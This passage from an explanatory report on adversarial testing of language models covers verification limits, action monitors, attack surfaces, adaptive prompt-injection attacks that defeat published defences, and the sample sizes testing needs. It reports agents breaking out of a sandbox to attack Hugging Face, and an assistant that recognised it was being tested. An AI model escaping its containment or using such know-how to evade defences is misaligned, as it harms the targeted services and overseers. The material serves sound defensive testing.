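| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 |
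| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 |
| Classifying images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 |
| Classifying images (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 |

Even a language model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, is more than 10,000 times the size of the transformers in this test. Their designers had kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The tools also only had to show that an image would keep its label if every colour value changed by at most 1/255 of its range, which is a much simpler question than whether a chatbot is exploitable.

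Verification may progress quickly. Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the competition, was built in two months with Claude Code. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that researchers will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters, although two of the main methods still work only on small networks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports only a few known works on verifying transformers.

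Apart from the size of the networks, verification is also difficult because the property being checked must be written as a formula. That is easy for "the label stays the same", but nobody has a formula for "does not help the user build a weapon". Using a classifier's output instead would make the question precise, but the classifier's errors would carry over into the proof.

Certified defences offer a more limited guarantee, a proof that no change of a stated kind, such as replacing words with listed synonyms, can alter the system's verdict. If each word in a 20-word request has five synonyms, the proof covers 6^20, or about 4 × 10^15, versions of the request. That is far more than anyone could test, but the proof doesn't cover requests that an attacker rewrites or spreads over several turns. Most defences for language models, including standard safety training, have no provable guarantee.

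Calculating the exact failure probability is infeasible even for a single prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 128 tokens per response, the tree has about 10^640 complete paths. Adding up the probabilities of only some of the harmful responses gives a lower bound on the failure probability. The method therefore uses a signal in the model's hidden states to search first where harmful responses seem most likely.

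One experiment on Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 1 had a total budget of about 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling with this budget found no failures, so it showed only that the failure probability was probably below 5.2%. The tree search proved that the probability was at least 0.00004%. The true value could lie anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The result also depends on a crude definition of harm, since any response that contained one of three listed terms counted as a failure.

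The method works well for proving that a rare failure is possible. In another experiment, it found an unlikely token after which the model gave a harmful answer. But a lower bound cannot show that a model is safe, and calculating it requires running the model.

Even a complete proof of safety would depend on assumptions outside the proof. Kang and Kim list four: the software that checks the proof is correct, the logical system is consistent, the formal definition captures what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model matches the deployed system. The first is not guaranteed, since a 2026 update to Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed three flaws that could have let it accept invalid proofs.

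Making a proof match the deployed system is a particular problem for neural networks. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but real computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to specify the software and hardware for checking alleged violations, because the order of the calculations can change a borderline result. Batching also changes this order in a live language model, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic might not hold on a busy server.

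### Restricting actions whatever the model writes

A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by controlling what an agent does instead of trying to predict what its model will write. In the framework of Amer and colleagues, a monitor can enforce a fixed list of forbidden actions exactly, provided it sees every action and can block it. If deleting the database is on the list, the deletion never happens, even if the model attempts it half the time.

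Static analysis is much more useful for the monitor and the permission settings, which are ordinary code and configuration that a reviewer can read. In some cases engineers can also prove the code correct. Czarniak recommends running agents in isolated containers and giving them short-lived credentials that work only for the repository and branch under review. An attacker may still take control of such an agent through an injected instruction, but can't use it to change other code.

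The guarantee covers only actions that are harmful in themselves. An email assistant has to send emails, and whether an email is harmful depends on what it says and who receives it. If the violation is delivering a forbidden message, the monitor must judge the message before it is sent, and if the policy is undecidable, the same theorem applies to the monitor as to any other guard. Some harmful programs likewise perform only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and the harm comes from what the file contains.

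A stricter design blocks any consequential action that untrusted text may have influenced. It requires determining what influenced the action, but not whether the text is malicious. If the system treats every output as untrusted once the agent has opened an outside email, it may block much of the agent's legitimate work. In a test, Xu and colleagues' tool removed about half of the unnecessary warning labels, and no attack got through. But the guarantee that the tool misses only about 1% of real influences holds on average for calls like those used to set it up, and an attacker can look for calls that are different.

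Restrictions also fail if the agent finds a path that the monitor doesn't cover. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on hacking exercises in an isolated test environment. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI had tested and validated this environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws and got out through the package registry, the only component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kang and Kim conclude that with a sandbox, testers have to determine whether the monitor covers every way out instead of whether the program is safe. This is usually easier, but it still has to be done.

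### What testing can and cannot settle

A single failed test refutes the claim that no input makes a system fail. But no number of passed tests can prove that claim unless they cover every case, which they never do for a language model. Repeated tests can support a narrower claim, such as an upper limit on the failure probability in the situations they sample.

Ordinary software has the same problem, even without random sampling. Bernardi and colleagues describe a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database that got through extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing.

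More capable AI attackers will make testing more informative because they find more of the existing weaknesses for the same effort, but their failure to find an attack still won't prove that a system is not exploitable. Kang and Kim show that if no algorithm can decide which systems are exploitable, any automated attacker that eventually stops searching will miss infinitely many exploitable ones, however well its developers trained it. A tester who sees only failed attacks can't tell whether no working attack exists or the search hasn't reached one yet.

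## What must adversarial testing cover?

Test results support conclusions only about the situations a tester has sampled, so the tester has to decide which situations to include. The attack surface is every combination of prompt, context, settings and safeguards that an attacker can reach. A factor can matter even if the attacker doesn't control it. For example, someone who emails the same hidden instruction to a thousand AI assistants can't edit their system prompts, but those prompts will vary, and the attack may need to work on only one assistant.

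Most jailbreak studies treat the attack success rate as depending only on the model and the attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* adds a third factor, the state that earlier context creates in the model. In a deployed system, several other factors also affect the rate.

### The dimensions of the attack surface

| Dimension | What can vary | Who usually sets it |
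|---|---|---|
| Goal | Forbidden advice, a leaked file, an unauthorised payment | Attacker |
| Wording | Phrasing, language, encoding, fictional framing | Attacker |
| Delivery channel | User's message, email, web page, tool output, image, audio | Attacker, among the channels the application reads |
| System prompt | Role, tone, safety reminders | Developer |
| Tools and permissions | Available actions and the limits on each | Developer |
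| Retrieved text and memory | Documents, search results, stored facts | Users and developer, sometimes the attacker |
| Conversation history | Number, order and content of earlier turns | User and model |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, top-p | Provider or developer |
| Model version | The model behind a product name | Provider or developer |
| Safeguards | Classifiers, monitors, human approval | Provider and developer |

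An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer controls every row.

The attacker's goal can change the success rate even when everything else stays the same. In the browsing-agent test described earlier, adaptive injections against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded about five times as often when the goal was to change the agent's answer as when it was to change something in an application. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes one test of a defence in which the attacker only has to make the model print a fixed phrase. That goal is easy to score, but a low success rate on it is weak evidence about how often an attacker could make an agent forward a confidential file.

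The delivery channel matters partly because a safeguard may cover one channel and not another. A filter that reads only the user's message will miss an instruction hidden in a picture. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, includes prompt injection in its 2026 list for language models. According to *第二週回顧*, a practitioner's test report in Chinese (Eric, 2026), the entry covers direct input, retrieved content, tool output, images, audio, video and context that persists between sessions.

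Persistent context allows attacks that span several sessions. A malicious email might plant a note in an assistant's memory on Monday, and the assistant might act on it on Thursday. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists this kind of memory poisoning among the threats that single-turn tests don't cover, along with unauthorised tool calls and attacks that spread from one agent to another. A tester who clears the memory after every run can't find these multi-session attacks.

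Memory of earlier messages can also distort a test. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited the public to email an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it leak a secret file. The assistant processed emails in batches, and when a batch opened with obvious attacks, it treated the rest more suspiciously. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that it was probably in a security exercise. Irarrázaval then gave each email a fresh context. A tester therefore needs fresh contexts to measure how often one message works, and separate tests with persistent memory to look for attacks that build up over time.

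A test should give the model the same tools and permissions as the live system. Eric tested a program that summarised documents and could only print its answer on the local machine. Eric points out that even if every attack had failed, the test would not have shown that the program was safe once connected to email or a browser.

Adversarial testing needs to cover the system with all its safeguards on, because that is the system users and attackers meet. It also needs to cover the system with individual safeguards switched off. This shows how much the system depends on each one, which matters if an attacker finds a way around it.

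### What it costs to test every combination

Suppose a tester has 200 harmful requests and wants to try each one with 10 system prompts, 5 conversation histories and 3 temperatures, making 20 attempts at every combination. The number of runs is

200 × 10 × 5 × 3 × 20 = 600,000

The price depends on what each run involves. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on 15,900 short attempts against GPT-4o, and at that rate 600,000 attempts would cost about $340. Agents are more expensive because they process more text and may call the model several times per run. Irarrázaval spent more than $500 on about 6,000 emails, or roughly 8 cents each, so 600,000 emails would cost about $50,000.

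Each further dimension multiplies the total number of runs. Adding four sets of tools, three delivery channels and two model versions would increase it 24-fold, to 14.4 million.

Pairwise testing is a common way to reduce such numbers. It includes every pair of values at least once, but not every combination of three or more. In the example, the system prompts, histories and temperatures form 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 combinations. Pairing every system prompt with every history takes at least 50 combinations, and 50 are enough if the tester spreads the temperatures evenly. The tester can number the system prompts from 1 to 10 and the histories from 1 to 5, add the two numbers for each pair, divide by 3, and use the remainder (0, 1 or 2) to select the temperature. Every temperature then appears with every system prompt and every history. With all 200 requests and 20 attempts at each combination, the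 total falls to 200,000 runs.

Covering every pair of values, instead of every combination, reduces the number of tests by more as the number of factors grows. With the extra tools, channels and model versions, there are 3,600 combinations, but 50 of them can still cover every pair.

The drawback is that each pairing of system prompt and history appears at only one of the three temperatures. If a failure requires a particular system prompt, history and temperature, the test has only a one in three chance of including that combination.

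Language models are prone to these failures because all three factors affect the same choice between refusal and compliance. Suppose refusal leads by 8 in the two-token example, and a particular system prompt and history each reduce that lead by 3. The table gives the chance of compliance.

| Context | Refusal's lead | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 8 | 0% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
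| One change | 5 | 0% | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| Both changes | 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 11.9% |

A pairwise test might combine this system prompt and this history only at T = 0, where the model never complies. At T = 1, it would include each only without the other, and 20 attempts with a 0.7% risk of failure per attempt would probably show no failures. The tester could therefore miss that the two together give a failure probability of 11.9% at T = 1.

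Experiments have found effects that depend on three factors together, though not on these three. On Llama 2 7B, the conscientiousness prompt raised the success rate of the LAA jailbreak by 56 points but that of PAIR by only 4. The effect of such prompts also changed with temperature, in ways that depended on the jailbreak. An earlier refusal raised Claude Opus 5's compliance with some types of request and lowered it with others.

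A reasonable compromise is to run the 50 pairwise combinations first, then test the system prompts and histories with the most failures at all three temperatures. Because the first stage can miss combinations like the one in the table, the tester should also include the exact combinations most common in live use. Most services run at a single temperature, and testing only that one would remove temperature as a factor.

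### Average risk and worst-case risk

A company needs different samples to find out how often its system fails in ordinary use and how badly it can fail when someone is trying to break it.

For ordinary use, the tester should draw conversations at random from real traffic, so that each situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a company runs one model under ten system prompts. For some type of request, the failure probability is 0.1% under nine of them and 20% under the tenth, which receives 1% of the traffic. The average risk is

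0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = about 0.3%

An attacker who can reach the tenth system prompt has a 20% chance of success on each attempt. A sample of 1,000 real conversations would include only about ten under that prompt, of which about two would fail. The tester might attribute these failures to chance without noticing that they share a system prompt.

A benchmark that gave each system prompt equal weight would report 2.1%, which is neither the average risk nor the worst case. Many published averages have this problem because evaluators choose the weights. Reflection reports that its Beam model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across conversation turns and categories of harm. This figure is useful for comparing models on the same test, but it doesn't show how Beam performs in its weakest category or how often it fails in ordinary use, which depends on what its users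 ask.

Real traffic is also a poor source of attacks. Most users never try to break the system, so a random sample mainly shows accidental failures, such as an assistant overlooking a hazard the user mentioned earlier. Past traffic also can't include attacks that nobody has tried yet.

To assess worst-case risk, the tester has to search for failures deliberately, using the result of each attempt to plan the next. Because the tester looks for the weakest points, the success rate estimates what an attacker with similar skill and resources could achieve, not how often users will see a failure. Real traffic can still supply realistic system prompts, documents and conversation histories to start from. An attacker will encounter the system in those contexts, and testers may not think to invent them.

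### Defences that pass fixed tests

Many developers test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted the attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

Two of these defences are meant to keep an agent on the task its user gave it. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for example with delimiters, so that the model can recognise it and ignore any instructions in it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An adaptive search raised the success rate above 95% for both defences.

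The search program repeatedly proposed several candidate attacks, ran them against the defended system and scored the results. A language model then suggested changes to the best ones to produce the next candidates. In other experiments, Nasr and colleagues trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for attacks that score well. This method succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a defence that adds optimised protective text to the prompt. The researchers read the successful attacks to make sure that none had merely fooled the scoring system.

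More than 500 people joined an online competition and produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. In one comparison, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a thorough evaluation should include human attackers because automated methods still miss attacks that skilled people find.

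A defence can pass a fixed test without being strong. The attacks in a public set worked on some earlier model, and a developer may have designed or trained the defence against those same attacks. RPO's developers, for example, optimised its protective text against previously generated attacks. Running a general-purpose attack such as GCG doesn't solve the problem if nobody adapts it to the defence. GCG also typically needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a string of just 20 tokens.

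The adaptive results also have limits, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and tested each defence alone. A real attacker may have less computing power, and a real product may combine several defences. They reply that a defence isn't secure if anyone can break it by running ordinary graphics processors for a day. That is a fair standard for calling a defence robust, but a defence that raises the number of attempts from ten to thousands is still useful when the provider can limit attempts or ban accounts. The study shows that the near-zero figures did not measure worst-case risk, but it doesn't show how much each defence would slow a typical attacker.

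Testers increasingly use trained attackers. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) note in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* that two defences, Instruction Hierarchy and SecAlign, had resisted fixed attacks well. They argue that a thorough evaluation needs stronger attacks, and they built RL-Hammer, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing with each other. OpenAI says it did this partly because its latest models had "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they scored too well for the tests to reveal remaining weaknesses.

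Once developers have trained a model on the attacks they found, those attacks become another fixed set. A good result on them shows that the model has learned to resist those attacks. To find out whether it also resists others, the tester needs attacks that weren't used in training, preferably found through a new adaptive search.

### Why more successful attacks can mean less coverage

Automated attackers can find thousands of successful injections that all use the same trick. Research from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology suggests that training a model on such a collection can leave it more vulnerable than training it on a smaller one. Zorz (2026) describes the study, which appeared in November 2026, in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*.

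The researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to retrain two copies of the model, one on each tool's successful attacks, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
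| Highest hijack rate after retraining | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

PISmith found far more attacks, but the model trained on them was easier to hijack. The difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be due to chance. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups the researchers tried, which is better evidence. They chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken an unprotected model on them, so the hijack rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

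The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as persuading the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse that trick on other tasks. PISmith's 7,132 successes came from about 385 tasks, or 18 to 19 per task, and RL-Hammer's from about 187 tasks, or 23 per task. The number of successes, and even the number of broken tasks, is therefore a poor measure of how many different weaknesses a tool has found.

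Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but the checks compared wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the researchers' measure, both collections gained few new techniques after the early part of training.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) observed a similar narrowing during training. An attacking model was rewarded only for successful attacks, while a defending model learned from those attacks. Tava measured variety by dividing the spread of the trained attacker's prompts for each harmful behaviour by the spread of the untrained attacker's prompts. A ratio of 1 means no loss of variety, and Tava counted a ratio below 0.75 as a clear reduction, provided that the attacks still worked. By this measure, the attacks became less diverse while their success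 rate kept rising. The experiment was small, with three training runs and 26 behaviours, and Tava decided when to stop after looking at intermediate results. However, a loss of variety is to be expected when the reward gives no credit for finding new attacks.

Sorting the successes by technique gives a better idea of coverage than counting them. Suppose one tool reports 1,000 successes, 950 using one technique and 50 using another, while a second tool reports 120 successes spread evenly over six techniques. The second tool has found six weaknesses, compared with two for the first. A developer who fixed everything in the first report could still be exposed to at least four of the techniques in the second.

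The Waterloo team built this idea into PIPETTE, a system that gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique it hasn't found before. *AutoPI* (2026) also guides its attacker with a taxonomy of techniques. PIPETTE then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, off-the-shelf attacks against the trained agents succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The two figures come from different tasks, so the gap isn't due only to adaptation, but it is another reason not to treat a low success rate for fixed attacks as the worst case.

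A count of techniques also depends on how finely the tester divides them, and a list made in advance has no category for an attack that nobody has thought of. The count covers only one row of the earlier table. Six techniques delivered by email to one agent with one system prompt leave most of the attack surface untested. A useful report therefore gives the number of distinct techniques for each goal, channel and configuration, and lists the untested combinations.

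A large number of failed attacks can be just as misleading. Irarrázaval's assistant received more than 6,000 emails from over 2,000 people and never leaked the secret. This is good evidence that the setup could withstand a large crowd of volunteers, but every attacker had the same goal and used the same channel against the same model and system prompt. The assistant was also told not to reply, so most senders learned little that could improve their next attempt. In the graphical-interface test described earlier, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against the same model.

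### Current guidance and tools

OWASP ranked prompt injection first in the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, as it had in the two previous editions. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few clean examples reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop injections. Another possibility is that attacks cause less harm in live systems than in tests, and incident counts can't show which explanation is right.

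OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. A tester can check those limits without finding a working injection, by making the agent's software issue a forbidden call directly, such as a request to delete a customer record, and checking whether the database rejects it. This check is usually deterministic, so it needs few repeats. The tester then needs repeated sampling only for harmful actions that the permissions allow.

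OWASP has separate risk lists for LLM applications and for agents. According to Respan, a company that sells software for monitoring language models, the LLM list applies while the model is one component of an application, and the agent list takes over once the model can call tools and carry memory between sessions. Many real incidents fall on the boundary, so OWASP recommends reading both.

The OWASP AI Testing Guide, whose first full version appeared in November 2025, gives more detailed advice. It covers the application, model, data and infrastructure, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The guide has separate tests for direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. The OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published in October 2026, divides a red-teaming exercise into eight phases. Testers map the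 attack surface before they try to exploit it, and later check whether an attack can persist.

A team can use such guidance to decide which dimensions to consider, but still has to choose the values, combinations and number of attempts for its own application. Eric followed the Testing Guide's principle of fixing the system and the evidence in advance, but had to choose the attacks independently. The test compared nine attacks and one clean control on the same document summariser, with five random seeds each. The attacks varied in wording, channel and history, while the model, system prompt and temperature stayed the same.

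A request that framed the forbidden output as fiction succeeded in three of five runs, and no other attack succeeded. Eric warns against reading this as a 60% success rate or counting the 50 runs as 50 different tests. The zeros are just as uncertain, because an attack with a 20% chance of success would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The experiment shows how a small team can keep a comparison fair, but it covers little of the attack surface and includes too few attempts to rank most of the attacks.

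Automated scanners make it easier to run more attacks. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA that sends a model sets of test prompts, including prompt injections. Scanning a bare model tests only its default state. To cover the application, the tester has to scan the model with the application's system prompt, retrieved documents and safeguards in place.

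What a scanner can find also depends on how many responses it samples for each prompt. With five responses, a scan has only a 41% chance of catching a prompt that fails 10% of the time. A scan report should therefore state the number of responses per prompt alongside the list of probes, and a tester should set that number deliberately instead of accepting the default.

AI laboratories use a wider range of methods on their own models. Reflection lists its own prompt-injection evaluation for Beam, two tests by the security company Gray Swan, a public bug bounty, outside red-teamers, and internal testing by people and machines. Anthropic's system cards report an adaptive attacker's success rate after different numbers of attempts. These methods address worst-case risk much better than one pass through a fixed set of prompts.

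A laboratory can't test the system prompt, tools, documents and permissions that each customer will use. Its results are a starting point for estimating how much the model contributes to the risk. Each customer has to test the model in its own application, because a model that does well in the laboratory's scenarios may do worse there.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one configuration, so a change in any row of the table of dimensions can make the result outdated. Reasons to test again include a new model version, a rewritten system prompt, an added tool, a new source of documents or a change to a safeguard. Even a change meant to improve safety needs testing, because safety reminders have raised the attack success rate on some models.

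A model can change without the developer's involvement. In November 2026, AI in Testing Daily's *Deterministic Controls for AI Testing Infrastructure* (2026) reported that GitHub was retiring Claude Opus 5 and two other models from the business plans of its coding assistant, Copilot. Default configurations would switch on the replacements automatically, while workflows tied to a retired model's name would stop working. A stopped workflow is better for security because someone has to notice it and can run the tests before choosing a replacement. After an automatic switch, a team may keep relying on results for a model it no longer uses. Replacing the judge, the model that labels the responses, can also change the measured failure rate even if the system under test hasn't changed.

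Ordinary regression tests aren't suited to failures that occur only some of the time. Dullien (2026), a security researcher at OpenAI, points out in the talk *An age of experimentation* that software teams are used to testing something once to see whether it still behaves as before. If an injection works 10% of the time, a single test will miss it nine times out of ten. The team should instead store the prompt with its full context and settings, run it many times on the old and new versions, and compare the failure rates.

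After a change in the model or its defences, the tester needs to run a new adaptive search as well as repeat the old attacks. Attackers developed the old prompts against the previous version, so a lower success rate may only mean that those prompts don't fit the new one. The search can use the old attacks as one starting point. A newly published attack technique is also a reason to search again, even if nothing in the system has changed.

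How much a tester needs to retest can depend on what changed. Adding one system prompt to the 600,000-run design creates 15 new combinations with the histories and temperatures, which need 60,000 runs. Replacing the model affects all 150 combinations, so the tester would have to repeat all 600,000 runs, or the 200,000 of the pairwise version. Providers can also change a service without announcing it, so a team can run a small, fixed sample on a regular schedule and repeat the larger test if the failure rate moves by more than chance would explain.

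## How many trials are enough, and how far can their results be extrapolated?

After choosing its prompts and configurations, a team has to decide how many times to run each one. The number depends on how rare a failure the team needs to rule out. Even a large test covers far fewer attempts than a widely used system will face, so researchers have developed ways to forecast what would happen over more attempts or more requests.

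### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester runs one prompt n times, with a new seed each time, and sees no failures. If the failure probability is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. At p = 3%, 100 attempts would all be safe only about 5% of the time, so after 100 clean attempts the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the general limit:

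upper limit on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Attempts without a failure | Upper limit on p (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

The limit is not an estimate of p, which could be much lower. A prompt that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts would get through 100 attempts without a failure about 90% of the time, and a prompt with a lower p would do so more often. The limit rises to 4.7% if the tester sees one failure in 100 attempts, and to 6.2% if the tester sees two.

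A clean result offers little reassurance about an attacker who can make as many attempts as the tester did. After 100 clean attempts, p could still be just under 3%, and an attacker with 100 attempts would then succeed about 95% of the time. This attacker's chance of success is at most 5% only if p is below about 0.05%. Showing that takes about 5,800 clean attempts, nearly 60 times as many as the attacker makes.

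Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a short test can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models without a jailbreak. For each request, they took one response under greedy decoding and sampled 10,000 at T = 1. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful response.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
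|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge labelled the responses. Even with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, it would record at least one false success for 63% of safe requests after 10,000 responses to each. The low figure for Olmo 3 suggests that such errors don't explain most of the increase for the weaker models, unless the judge is less accurate on their responses.

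Sampling 10,000 responses per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. They created an unsafe version of each model by changing its hidden states in a direction that weakens refusal, and sampled from that version. They weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful responses in 500 attempts, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated failure probability is then 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 attempts on the original model, the tester would probably have seen no failures and could only have concluded that the failure probability was below 0.6%.

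The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a commercial service can't use it, though the provider can. It can also miss failures if the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harmful response that the original model would give.

### Why repeats of one prompt are weak evidence about others

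The rule of three puts an upper bound on the failure probability of only the exact prompt the tester ran. Even thousands of clean runs of that prompt don't rule out a high failure probability when the same request is worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, with no attempt to make them more effective, and the estimated failure probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

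When a test uses several prompts and repeats each one, the total number of runs therefore overstates the evidence about prompts in general. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which survey statisticians call the design effect:

effective number of trials = (total runs) / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. The correlation is 0 if every prompt has the same failure probability and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never fails. With 100 prompts, 10 runs of each and a correlation of 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.8, or 8.2, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 122 independent trials.

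If none of those 1,000 runs failed, the rule of three would put the average failure probability below 0.3% using all the runs, but only below about 2.5% using the effective number. The second figure is approximate because the design effect corrects the variance of an average and was not meant for counts near zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends modelling the variation between prompts directly. The tester also can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, since every result is the same, and has to take a value from an earlier test. The most cautious choice is a correlation of 1, which treats 100 prompts as 100 trials however often the tester repeats them.

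Prompts can also resemble each other, because benchmark developers often produce hundreds of them from a modest number of templates. A model that resists one prompt from a template is more likely to resist the others. If 100 prompts come from 10 templates, and results within each template have a correlation of 0.5, the prompts provide only about as much information as 18 independent ones.

A published result may leave out the numbers needed for these corrections. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a system card that reported a problem on 4 of 328 prompts, after sampling five responses to each. The 95% confidence interval for the share of prompts with the problem is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card didn't report how many of those were bad. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses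 were bad, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

The design effect also shows how to spend a fixed number of runs. The table gives the effective number of trials from 1,000 runs.

| Prompts × runs of each | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 × 2 | 833 | 556 |
| 100 × 10 | 357 | 122 |
| 10 × 100 | 48 | 12 |

A new prompt always improves an estimate of the average failure rate more than a repeat does. With 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.8 between repeats of the same prompt, even unlimited repeats are only as informative as 125 independent trials.

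New prompts usually take more work than repeat runs, because someone has to write and check them. If a new prompt uses as much of the budget as c runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, then running each prompt about √(c × (1 − ρ) / ρ) times gives the most precise average for a given budget. With c = 100, that is 5 runs per prompt at a correlation of 0.8 and 20 at a correlation of 0.2.

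When a tester runs out of new requests, the best use of the remaining calls is to reword the old ones. Messing simulated this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One strategy used each call for a new question, and its error stopped falling once it had used every question. A strategy that then varied the wording of the instructions eventually halved that error. The simulation measured accuracy on knowledge questions, but the large effect of rewording on harmful requests suggests that trying new requests first and rewordings second makes sense for safety tests too.

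Repeats are essential, however, for estimating how likely an attacker is to break a request by trying many times. A reasonable plan is to run many prompts a few times each, then use the remaining trials to repeat those that broke the model or came close, along with a random sample of the others. The extra runs should stay out of the average, or they will make the system look worse than it is.

### How many samples give a stable label

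Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* calculates how many responses a tester needs to identify the label a prompt usually gets. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen repeatedly drew a few of the stored responses to each prompt, took their most common label, and compared it with the most common label in the full set. The full set had five responses at a single temperature, or 20 when all four temperatures were combined. The table shows how often the two labels agreed.

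| Responses drawn | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All temperatures mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 | full set | full set | full set | full set | 96.3% |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | 97.8% |

For more than 97% agreement with the full set of responses, a tester needs one response at T = 0, three at T = 0.3, five at T = 0.7 or T = 1, and ten when mixing temperatures. These numbers are probably too low, because the full set is a small sample and includes the responses drawn. At any one temperature it contains only five responses, so drawing five guarantees agreement.

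The numbers also concern typical behaviour, which is of limited use for security. If a prompt breaks the model 20% of the time, "refusal" will be the most common label in about 94% of tests with five responses, yet an attacker with five attempts will succeed at least once 67% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 29 attempts if the failure rate is 10% and 299 if it is 1%.

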